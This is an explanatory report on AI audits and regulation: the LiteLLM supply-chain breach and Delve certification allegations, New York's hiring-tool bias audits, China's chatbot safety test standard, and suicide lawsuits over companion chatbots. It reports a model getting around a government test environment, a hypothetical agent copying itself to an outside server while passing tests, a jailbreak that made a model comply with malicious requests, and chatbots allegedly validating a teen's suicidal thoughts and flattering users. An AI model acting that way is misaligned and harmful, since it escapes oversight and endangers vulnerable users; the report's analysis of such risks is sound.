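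Even that short window was dangerous. A week later, developers and their automated systems were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day, or roughly 97,000 times every 40 minutes. Far fewer computers were probably infected, since many of those downloads would have been of older versions. LiteLLM had not "pinned" the scanner, meaning fixed its exact version, but it had pinned the components of its official packaged image, so customers who used that image were not affected.

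At the time, LiteLLM described itself on its website as "SOC-2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified". Two days after the attack, TechCrunch reported that a start-up called Delve had handled the certification. Delve's role attracted attention because the start-up had already been accused of fraud.

### The accusations against Delve

Delve sells software that gathers the evidence for security audits, and it promised customers results in days instead of months. In December 2025 a spreadsheet with links to its clients' confidential audit reports leaked. The following March an anonymous customer accused the company of "fake compliance as a service" in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), drawing on the leak and several clients' experiences.

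DeepDelver alleges that Delve's platform supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, the same ten risks for every client's risk assessment, and three ready-made security incidents that clients could accept as a drill. DeepDelver also alleges that a public page listing the client's security measures was available before the client had done any work. The most serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without checking. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve is also accused of producing reports that described controls as effective although evidence of access reviews or incident tests was missing.

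Some of the figures come from *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software and so has a reason to dramatise. The post reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports shared the same text. That alone proves little, since the profession prescribes much of the wording of an auditor's opinion. If all 259 Type II reports also contained the same gibberish, typed in as test data, that is harder to explain innocently.

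Delve denies the accusations, saying that it does not conduct audits, that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that the "pre-filled evidence" critics described was standard templates. It also offered clients free re-audits and penetration tests. In April its founders said that a "malicious actor" had bought the product under false pretences and taken internal data. That claim and the accusations could both be true, since someone who obtained the reports improperly might still describe them correctly.

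DeepDelver also admits that their company adopted Delve's policies knowing they were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. The admission makes the account a little more believable, since people rarely invent facts that embarrass themselves, and it suggests that some clients wanted a document more than an examination. DeepDelver's company had bargained the price of a SOC 2 package down from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included. Oliver argues in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that businesses had already turned SOC 2 into a box-ticking exercise, though he stresses that he hasn't verified the claims about Delve.

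WeMoral reports that the start-up programme Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, which it had backed, in early April, and that a class action naming Delve began in a federal court in California on 21 April. The AICPA's peer review body, which checks the work of accounting firms, told its reviewers to look for identical risk assessments and tests across different clients. None of these steps is a finding that Delve fabricated evidence. Mercor, an AI data supplier, faced a separate lawsuit after it was breached. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* blames that breach on Mercor's trust in "a fraudulent compliance startup", but the complaint it describes alleges that Mercor itself failed to maintain basic protections.

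### Would a sound audit have stopped the attack?

The scandal and the breach may not be causally linked. LiteLLM has not said that its own reports were false, and an honest auditor could have missed the same weaknesses. The table is a rough estimate based on LiteLLM's account of the causes and on how SOC 2 audits usually work.

| Control | What a sound audit would probably have found | Likely effect on the attack |
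|---|---|---|
| Scanning software for flaws | In place | None, since the scanner was the way in |
| Two-step login for staff | In place, or a gap that is easy to fix | None, since a stolen publishing key works without it |
| Review of suppliers | In place for paid suppliers; free tools often missing from the list | Small, since Trivy was a reputable product |
| Regular replacement of keys | Perhaps a gap | Small |
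| Fixed versions of build tools | A gap, if the auditor looked at the build system in detail | Large |
| Separate environments for scanning and publishing | A gap, if the auditor looked beyond staff permissions | Large |
| Plan for responding to incidents | In place | None on the theft; less damage afterwards |

The attackers had at most about five days between the poisoning of Trivy and the release of the malicious LiteLLM versions. A company that replaces its keys every 90 days would have had roughly a one in eighteen chance of replacing them in that time, yet an auditor could truthfully record "keys replaced regularly". Keys that expire within minutes would have been far better, and LiteLLM now plans to use them.

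Pinning a component to a fixed version may not protect a company either. The attackers also hijacked some of Trivy's tags, the labels developers use to request a particular version, so a build system that asked for a fixed label could still have fetched a malicious copy. Pinning to a cryptographic fingerprint of the component's contents is safer. Both methods count as pinning, and only an auditor who knew about this kind of attack would ask which one the company used.

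A sound audit would therefore have made the attack somewhat less likely, but probably would not have prevented it. The two measures with a large effect are ones a vendor has to think of including. SOC 2's criteria on access and suppliers are broad enough for a demanding auditor to insist on both measures, but many auditors would accept a list of staff permissions and a folder of suppliers' certificates. Apostol similarly concludes in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that standard audits don't by themselves prevent malicious code from arriving through an outside component.

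After the attack, LiteLLM divided its build system into four isolated parts, started signing its releases so users can check their origin, and set up a group to write threat models. A threat model is the security engineer's version of a harm model and describes an attacker, a route and a target. The company also said it would seek its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate again, this time with Delve's competitor Vanta and auditors it had yet to name. The engineering changes relate directly to what went wrong in March, but the new certificates will mostly help with sales unless the auditors examine the build system much more closely than auditors usually do.

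### A ratio for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires a different kind of audit, one that measures how an AI tool affects people. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

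The rules that the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) adopted require the auditor to compare groups by sex and by race or ethnicity. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest group's selection rate

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 50 of the men and 40 of the women to the next round. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

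Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may discriminate, and the employer may have to justify it. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might well face a lawsuit under other laws.

A good ratio is no evidence that the tool picks good candidates. Software that chose people by coin toss would score close to 1.0, and so would software that reliably picked the worst men and the worst women. An employer would normally want to compare the tool's scores with later job performance, but the law doesn't require this.

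A Local Law 144 audit also does not cover disability. If a video interview tool rewarded fluent speech and rejected all ten applicants who stammer, five men and five women, the ratio for sex would hardly change. The audit leaves out age too, which was the basis of the first American settlement over discrimination by hiring software. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 over a system that automatically rejected older applicants.

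Impact ratios are also unreliable for small groups. If only ten men and ten women apply, selecting one more woman can raise the ratio from 0.8 to 1.0. The city therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sound, but it means the smallest groups, often Native Americans, get no figure.

The rules define the ratio precisely but are vague about most other things. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had already raised the problem in comments to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, noting that the law didn't define what would make an audit adequate. The rules do define independence, although the employer still picks and pays the auditor.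 Under the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

The best evidence on how employers responded comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time.

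A rate of 5% may not mean widespread disobedience, because the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two companies can therefore use the same software on the same kinds of applicants while only one needs an audit, and each company judges for itself whether it needs one. A recruiter with 1,000 applications who reads only the 50 with the highest scores might sincerely describe the score as one factor among several, even though nobody looked at the other 950.

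Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website. On a plain reading of the law, only some of them are violations.

| Why a searcher might find nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
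| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is using the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and is keeping it private | Yes |
| It sends the notice to candidates by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents somewhere obscure | Arguably |

An outsider can't tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 employers used tools that the law covers, and nobody knows that number. If a tenth did, 14 reports would mean that about half of them complied. If 60% did, the rate would be about 9%. The count of 14 is also uncertain, because some employers may publish an audit they don't need. One posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not apply to it.

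Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York, which is the study's clearest sign that the law changed anyone's behaviour. Whether that change made hiring fairer depends on how biased the people who replaced the software are, and the law doesn't require employers to audit them.

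Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to post it. Auditors have an interest in saying that the market needs them, but Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8, for reasons they could not establish.

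An employer with a bad audit result has good reason not to post it. Posting it could give a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination suit, while withholding it risks a fine of at most $547,500 a year, by the researchers' estimate. In practice the risk was much smaller, since the researchers knew of no complaint to the city by the time they published. Employers with good results don't have this reason to withhold them, so the public record would look reassuring even if half the tools in use were unfair.

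The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The search also took place a few months after the law began, and more employers may have complied since.

### How the city checked

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of their auditors and the public posting. City officials had not used their own investigation workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

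The department relied mainly on complaints, but people had trouble getting complaints to it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a working helpline would miss most violations, because applicants rejected by software will rarely know that software was involved.

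Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified the 32 companies as publishing audits, so the 17 potential violations came from employers that had at least tried to comply in public. The comparison is strong evidence about the department's checking, but almost no evidence about the much larger group of employers that had posted nothing.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and review published audits more closely, but it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but given how the law works, it would be unlikely to see such evidence even if the problem existed. Timko and Schmidt's account of the audit says the law allows proactive enforcement, while Wright and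 colleagues thought the department had no power to investigate on its own initiative. Perhaps both are partly right, and the department may search public websites but can't easily make an employer that discloses nothing hand over its records.

In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who sell software for these audits, want other legislators to learn from the law's limits on data and on the groups it covers. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that scores candidates, however the employer claims to use it, and collecting all the audits in one public register. A missing audit would then be much easier to interpret, because an employer that used a scoring tool and had no entry in the register would be breaking the law.

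Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Because the law prohibits the discrimination itself, an Illinois employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can't comply just by publishing the number. The employer has a reason to fix the tool, but it may also have a reason not to calculate the ratio.

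## China's security requirements for generative AI services

New York makes employers publish a bias ratio but sets no pass mark. China does set pass marks for public AI services, along with how many questions to ask a model and which kinds of answer count as failures. No other list comes so close to a government's own definition of a safe chatbot. (The Chinese word in its title, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security", so translations differ.)

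### From the 2023 measures to the standard in force

The list grew out of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a bank's internal assistant. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator, a procedure known as filing. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The CAC had listed 346 filed services by the end of March 2025. It publishes their names but not their test results.

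The measures did not specify what the assessment should contain. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, supplied the details in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). A provider marks each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", or hires an outside assessor to do so. If the provider does the assessment itself, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legality must sign the report. A provider that does not meet a provision can explain how another measure achieves the same effect.

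The current text is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It was published on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so compliance is in theory voluntary. But officials use it to support the filing process, which a company must complete before it can lawfully open its chatbot to the public. The drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, whose own services are assessed against the standard.

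The tests barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but the new standard changes their status. It keeps the 90% pass mark for a model's answers in the body and moves most of the other numbers, including the size of the keyword library and the refusal rates, to an appendix of reference methods.

### Thirty-one risks

Both versions list 31 risks in five groups, and they set a minimum amount of test material for each risk.

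| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | Questions to refuse per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power; separatism; terrorism; pornography | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity; gender; age; health | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement; leaked trade secrets | None | 20 | None |
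| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Privacy; defamation; endangering someone's health | None | 20 | None |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers, for example about medicine | None | 20 | None |

The minimum numbers of keywords and test questions are a fair guide to the drafters' priorities. The requirements treat endangering national security and harming the national image as one risk, which needs at least 200 keywords and 50 test questions. Endangering another person's physical or mental health needs at least 20 questions and no keywords. Part of this gap may have a technical reason, since a program can search for a banned slogan more easily than for bad medical advice, but that wouldn't explain the difference in test questions.

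### Taking the test

A company that follows the reference methods goes through six steps.

1. It samples every source of training data, before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of a source is "illegal and unhealthy" information, which mainly means the first four groups in the table, the company can't use that source.
2. It checks the training data as a whole. People read at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% must be clean.
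3. It builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week.
4. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates them every month. People judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and software judges the answers to another sample of at least 1,000. Each time, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
5. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the first two groups. The model must refuse at least 95% of a random 300.
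6. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as gender and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a random 300.

In the fourth step, testers judge the model's raw output, so a company can't pass by adding a filter that hides bad answers. The sixth step prevents a company from passing by having the model refuse every question that mentions China.

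Suppose a company tests a new chatbot and gets these results.

| Test | Sample | Needed | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 931 | Pass |
| Clean answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 918 | Pass |
| Refusals of forbidden questions | 300 | At least 285 | 288 | Pass |
| Refusals of permitted questions | 300 | At most 15 | 21 | Fail |

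The chatbot fails because it refused 21 questions that it should have answered, perhaps about the customs of an ethnic minority or the life of a revolutionary hero. The company could retrain it to refuse less, but if it then refused only 283 of the forbidden questions, it would fail the other refusal test.

The 90% requirement applies to the whole sample and not to each risk, so the 69 bad answers in the first row don't affect the result, whatever they were about. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 about danger to someone's health, so a sample of 1,000 would include about ten. A chatbot that answered all ten dangerously would lose one percentage point. If it failed every question on nine of the 20-question risks but all its other answers were acceptable, it would still have about a 95% chance of passing on a given sample.

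The test questions target the risks, while most users ask about other things, so a 90% score doesn't mean that one in ten everyday answers is harmful. The more serious weakness is that the company writes its own questions and could make the test easy without breaking the rules, much as a vendor can choose undemanding controls for a SOC 2 report.

Officials test the models themselves as well as reviewing the paperwork. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that the CAC was testing companies' models with batches of questions, many about political topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the company had to ask its peers for advice before the model passed months later. Companies therefore have some reason to be stricter than the published numbers require.

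### Keyword lists, classifiers and refusals

Chinese products have safeguards that closely resemble the requirements. DeepSeek's researchers described those for its R1 model in *Nature* in 2025. The system compares each user message with a list of keywords. If one matches, a second model evaluates the conversation to determine whether to withdraw it. Running the cheaper check first is a sensible way to save money, but a harmful request that contains none of the keywords never reaches the second model.

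Alibaba has published a report on its training methods, adversarial testing and content screening tools, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. Alibaba also released Qwen3Guard in September 2025, a free classifier that sorts prompts and answers into categories. Most of the categories, such as violence, self-harm and personal data, resemble those used by Amazon and Microsoft, but "politically sensitive topics" has no equivalent among the 29 built-in checks in the American cloud products. Alibaba defines this category as deliberate falsehoods about governments, history or public figures, which is much narrower than the first group in the Chinese standard. Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe", and the operator decides whether to block content with that label, which is useful to a company whose customers live under different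 laws.

The 2025 standard also requires a keyword library on phones and other devices that run a model locally, and the library has to update whenever the device is online.

Researchers have measured the effect on what models will discuss. In January 2025 Promptfoo, a company that makes AI testing tools, gave DeepSeek-R1 1,360 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, and it refused about 85% of them. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models a broader set of 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's refused 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also more often wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

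Some of this could come from the training data, because a censored internet contains less about Liu. But the Chinese models also refused more often in English, where their training data presumably included uncensored material, so deliberate training or filtering probably played a part. Neither study can separate the effect of the standard from that of older censorship rules, which Chinese internet companies had followed for years.

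The same models were much weaker against other kinds of misuse. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reported in September 2025 that a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government, and it tested the downloadable model without the safeguards of DeepSeek's own service. Even so, a gap that large is hard to attribute to bias, and it fits the incentives the standard creates. The standard directs companies to monitor for malicious inputs, but its reference methods don't require any jailbreaks among the test questions.

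### Do company policies follow the law?

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), the broadest comparison of AI companies' rules with governments' rules, also covers China. It is based on a line-by-line reading of eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI developers. It sorts every risk named in these documents into a four-level tree. The lowest level contains 314 specific risks, such as "gender discrimination" paired with a particular activity. These are grouped into 45 categories, then 16 broader groups, and finally four headings: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

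DeepSeek's and Baidu's policies each covered more than 90% of the 20 categories the researchers found in China's 2023 measures. Some categories appeared in no other developer's policies, including "disrupting social order", which covers subverting state authority. This is good evidence that local law shapes companies' written policies.

The two gaps in the companies' coverage concern AI systems that operate unsafely on their own and advice in heavily regulated fields such as medicine. The measures identify automatic control, medical information and psychological counselling as sensitive uses. Instead of setting rules on these, the companies' terms made users bear the risks of relying on the service, including the risk of wrong answers. DeepSeek and Baidu adopted the law's content bans almost completely, but passed much of the responsibility for accuracy to users, who are the most likely to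 suffer from a mistake.

Outside China, company policies matched regulation less closely. Together, the companies' policies covered more risks than the governments' did. Self-harm, for example, was a common subject in company policies but not in the regulations. A 2023 White House order warned against using AI to undermine workers' rights, but no company's policy mentioned this. So companies don't simply copy the law, and they may also write rules to avoid lawsuits, bad publicity or harm to their users.

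The study measures what companies' written policies prohibit. A ban on malware in the terms of service counts as coverage even if the model writes malware on request. The researchers warn that wide coverage doesn't reflect a company's actual safety work, and that some of the Chinese categories amount to censorship. They also left out frontier frameworks, in which developers explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, so the study understates how much some companies had written about those risks.

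The taxonomy dates from June 2024. In July a related team released AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 prompts that tests models against the same 314 risks. This partly extends compliance checks from paperwork to behaviour. The policies have since changed a good deal. President Trump revoked the White House order in January 2025, and China's national standard came out three months later.

### What the 31 risks leave out

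The Chinese list covers some real harms well. A model that passes has had at least some testing for racial abuse, defamation and leaked personal details, and a customer can find out exactly what the tests involved.

The standard's rule on personal data may be too strict to follow. Assessors take at least 4,000 random items from the training data, and every item containing personal information needs either the person's consent or another legal ground. If one item in 1,000 has neither, the chance of drawing a sample with no such items is 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2%. A company that trains on the open web can't ask everyone for consent, so it presumably relies on other grounds, such as the provision in Chinese privacy law that permits reasonable use of information people have already made public. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the State Administration for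 Market Regulation's standard, thinks it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

None of the 31 risks is about what a model can do. In its 2024 document, TC260 did tell providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for models that could help write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no questions, sample or pass mark to this advice, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage.

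The omission is only partial, because an assessor could file a recipe for nerve gas under terrorism, national security or "other content prohibited by laws". But these categories cover only dangerous text. A company's agent that copied itself to an outside server while giving polite, accurate answers to all 1,000 questions would get a perfect score. The problem is not purely hypothetical. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

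### The governance framework catches up

Chinese officials have written about these dangers since 2024, though mostly in documents without legal force. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published that September under the CAC's guidance, acknowledged that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, was more specific. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as a non-binding guide that pairs nearly thirty risks with technical countermeasures. For weapons, the guide recommends keeping sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training. For loss of control, it recommends "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and that people make the final decision at critical stages. It also proposes grading AI systems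 by their intelligence, use and scale of use.

This is much closer to a harm model than the 31 risks, because it describes how a disaster could happen and where someone could interrupt it. But it is uneven: Version 2.0 warns that criminals could turn openly available models into malicious ones, and its countermeasure is to "strengthen" the assessment of how security flaws spread. Chinese companies release many of the world's leading open models, so this gap affects people well beyond China.

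TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, focuses more on AI systems that take actions. Its preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that its pace and direction could escape human control. The longest of its three appendices is a framework for managing the risks of agents. The document also calls innovation the first priority, consistent with Sheehan and Singer's earlier judgement that Beijing gave development more weight than risk. They found that control of political content had driven China's binding AI rules until then, and they didn't expect that to change.

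The more practical rules have focused on agents. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other bodies told developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper agent behaviour, The Straits Times reported. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. A standards body has also published a 90-page report that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A state-led safety benchmark for AI models covers the older concerns of data leaks and false answers, Chen (2026) reported in July in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

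Some of these ideas could reach the filing checklist quickly. TC260 drafted a plan for turning the first framework into standards within four months, and its rules on labelling AI-generated content were in force within a year. The EU and California already attach legal duties to catastrophic risk, so China wouldn't be the first. Much would depend on how the drafters wrote the test. An assessor can easily confirm that an agent has a stop button. Checking whether the button works on an agent that has started copies of itself elsewhere requires a safe test environment, and can't be done with 300 questions from a company's own list.

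## Health and companion chatbots: privacy rules and self-harm

China's filing tests for chatbots include a few questions about danger to someone's health. HIPAA has none, because it regulates the privacy and security of patients' records. Vendors advertise health chatbots as "HIPAA compliant", and a patient could easily take that as a promise that the advice is safe.

### When HIPAA applies to a chatbot

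Because HIPAA covers health information only in the hands of insurers, most care providers and their contractors, its reach depends on who runs the chatbot. Suppose a woman writes, "I have bipolar disorder and I've stopped sleeping." If she writes this to her hospital's assistant, it is protected health information (PHI). If she writes it to ordinary ChatGPT on her phone, HIPAA doesn't apply, because OpenAI is neither treating her nor working for anyone who is. (Other laws may apply, including state privacy statutes and the FTC's power to punish companies that break their privacy promises.)

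Before a hospital sends protected health information (PHI) to an AI company, the two must sign a business associate agreement. In this contract, the company promises to use the data only for agreed purposes, protect it, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. Under OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), customers without such an agreement may not use the company's services with PHI.

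OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists products including ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Clinicians and a programming interface with modified data retention. Ordinary consumer ChatGPT isn't on the list. OpenAI offers no HIPAA agreement for ChatGPT Business, so a therapy practice on that plan would need to switch before pasting in patient notes.

No government body certifies software as HIPAA compliant. The label usually means that the vendor offers certain security features and will sign a business associate agreement. For ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI lists access controls, audit logs, a choice of storage region, limits on retention and a promise not to train on the data. It says these "support" compliance, which is more accurate than calling the product compliant, since a hospital can still break the law by giving the wrong staff access. These measures all protect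 patient records, while the protection against bad advice is a separate statement that clinicians make the final decisions.

Consumers get similar features without the same legal protection. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in the consumer app where people can connect their medical records. OpenAI promised extra encryption and no training on the conversations. HIPAA doesn't protect the data a patient moves there, so she is relying on OpenAI's promises and general consumer law.

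### A conversation that breaks no privacy rule

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant for people recovering from surgery. One evening, a patient writes that he isn't sleeping and that his family would be better off without him. He asks to cancel his remaining appointments, then asks for help with letters to his children. The assistant is sympathetic throughout. It cancels the appointments, helps with the letters and wishes him good night.

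The hospital has a business associate agreement with the AI company. Its systems encrypt the conversation, keep it in the agreed region and record everyone who opens it, and the AI company doesn't train on it. An auditor checking the handling of protected health information would find nothing wrong. But the assistant never asked the man whether he was thinking about suicide, and nobody at the hospital knew about the conversation until morning.

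A nurse would probably have connected the three messages, asked him directly and brought in a colleague. A filter that checks one message at a time might miss the danger, since people cancel appointments and write to their children every day. HIPAA would have allowed a call for help, because it lets a hospital share information in good faith to prevent a serious and imminent threat to someone's life. But it doesn't require the call, so a checklist drawn from HIPAA has no item for it. The Security Rule may well reduce breaches in hospitals, but preventing a breach would not have helped this man.

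Protecting a user's data and protecting the user can require opposite actions. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That policy is defensible, because people may stop confiding in a service that sends police to their door, and such visits sometimes go badly. But whether to call the police is a decision about the user's safety, which a privacy rule can't settle.

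The same gap exists for ordinary medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. If they are right, encrypting her data would not have protected her.

### The deaths, the lawsuits and the product changes

The first widely known case concerned Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of such conversations. His mother sued that October, and the same day the company announced a pop-up pointing users to a suicide hotline. *SB 1119* (2026), a briefing for Californian legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists an earlier death that became public only later, that of Juliana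 Peralta, who was 13 when she died in November 2023. Her family sued in September 2025.

OpenAI had some warning from research. In March 2025 it and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most each day reported more loneliness and dependence. The trial couldn't establish that heavy use caused the loneliness. A month later, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

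Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed on 26 August 2025, his parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods. Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, OpenAI could detect at least some of the risk but had not connected its detector to anything that would interrupt the conversation or alert a person. OpenAI denies responsibility. It replied in court that Adam had long-standing risk factors and had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had suggested more than 100 times that he seek help.

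The main safeguards arrived in roughly this order.

| Safeguard | Introduced or announced | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide hotline pop-up on Character.AI | October 2024 | Litigation (Setzer) |
| Break reminders in long ChatGPT sessions | August 2025 | Publicity about users' delusions, and internal research |
| Linked parent accounts and distress alerts in ChatGPT | September 2025 | Litigation (Raine) |
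| Parental controls on Meta's AI characters | October 2025 | Publicity about Meta's internal rules for chats with children |
| Retraining of ChatGPT on self-harm conversations | October 2025 | Internal research, with the Raine suit already under way |
| Character.AI's ban on users under 18 | October 2025 | Litigation |
| Published crisis protocols; three-hourly reminders for known minors | January 2026 | Statute (SB 243) |
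| Annual counts of crisis referrals | Due July 2027 | Statute (SB 243) |
| Time limits for children, with memory off by default | Due July 2027 | Statute (Adam's Law) |

Lawsuits and bad publicity preceded most of the changes that affect conversations. The statutes also followed litigation. Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 about three months after Setzer's mother sued. This order of events doesn't prove what caused each change, and companies usually start work well before they announce it.

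### Where the cases stand

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle with several families, including Setzer's mother. The settlements leave open whether a chatbot company is legally responsible for such a death.

In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and none had a reported verdict.

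Much of the public debate concerns children, but many of the people in these cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' summary of eight of the cases. Five involve the death of a person, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 respectively. Even a perfect age check would not have protected the three adults.

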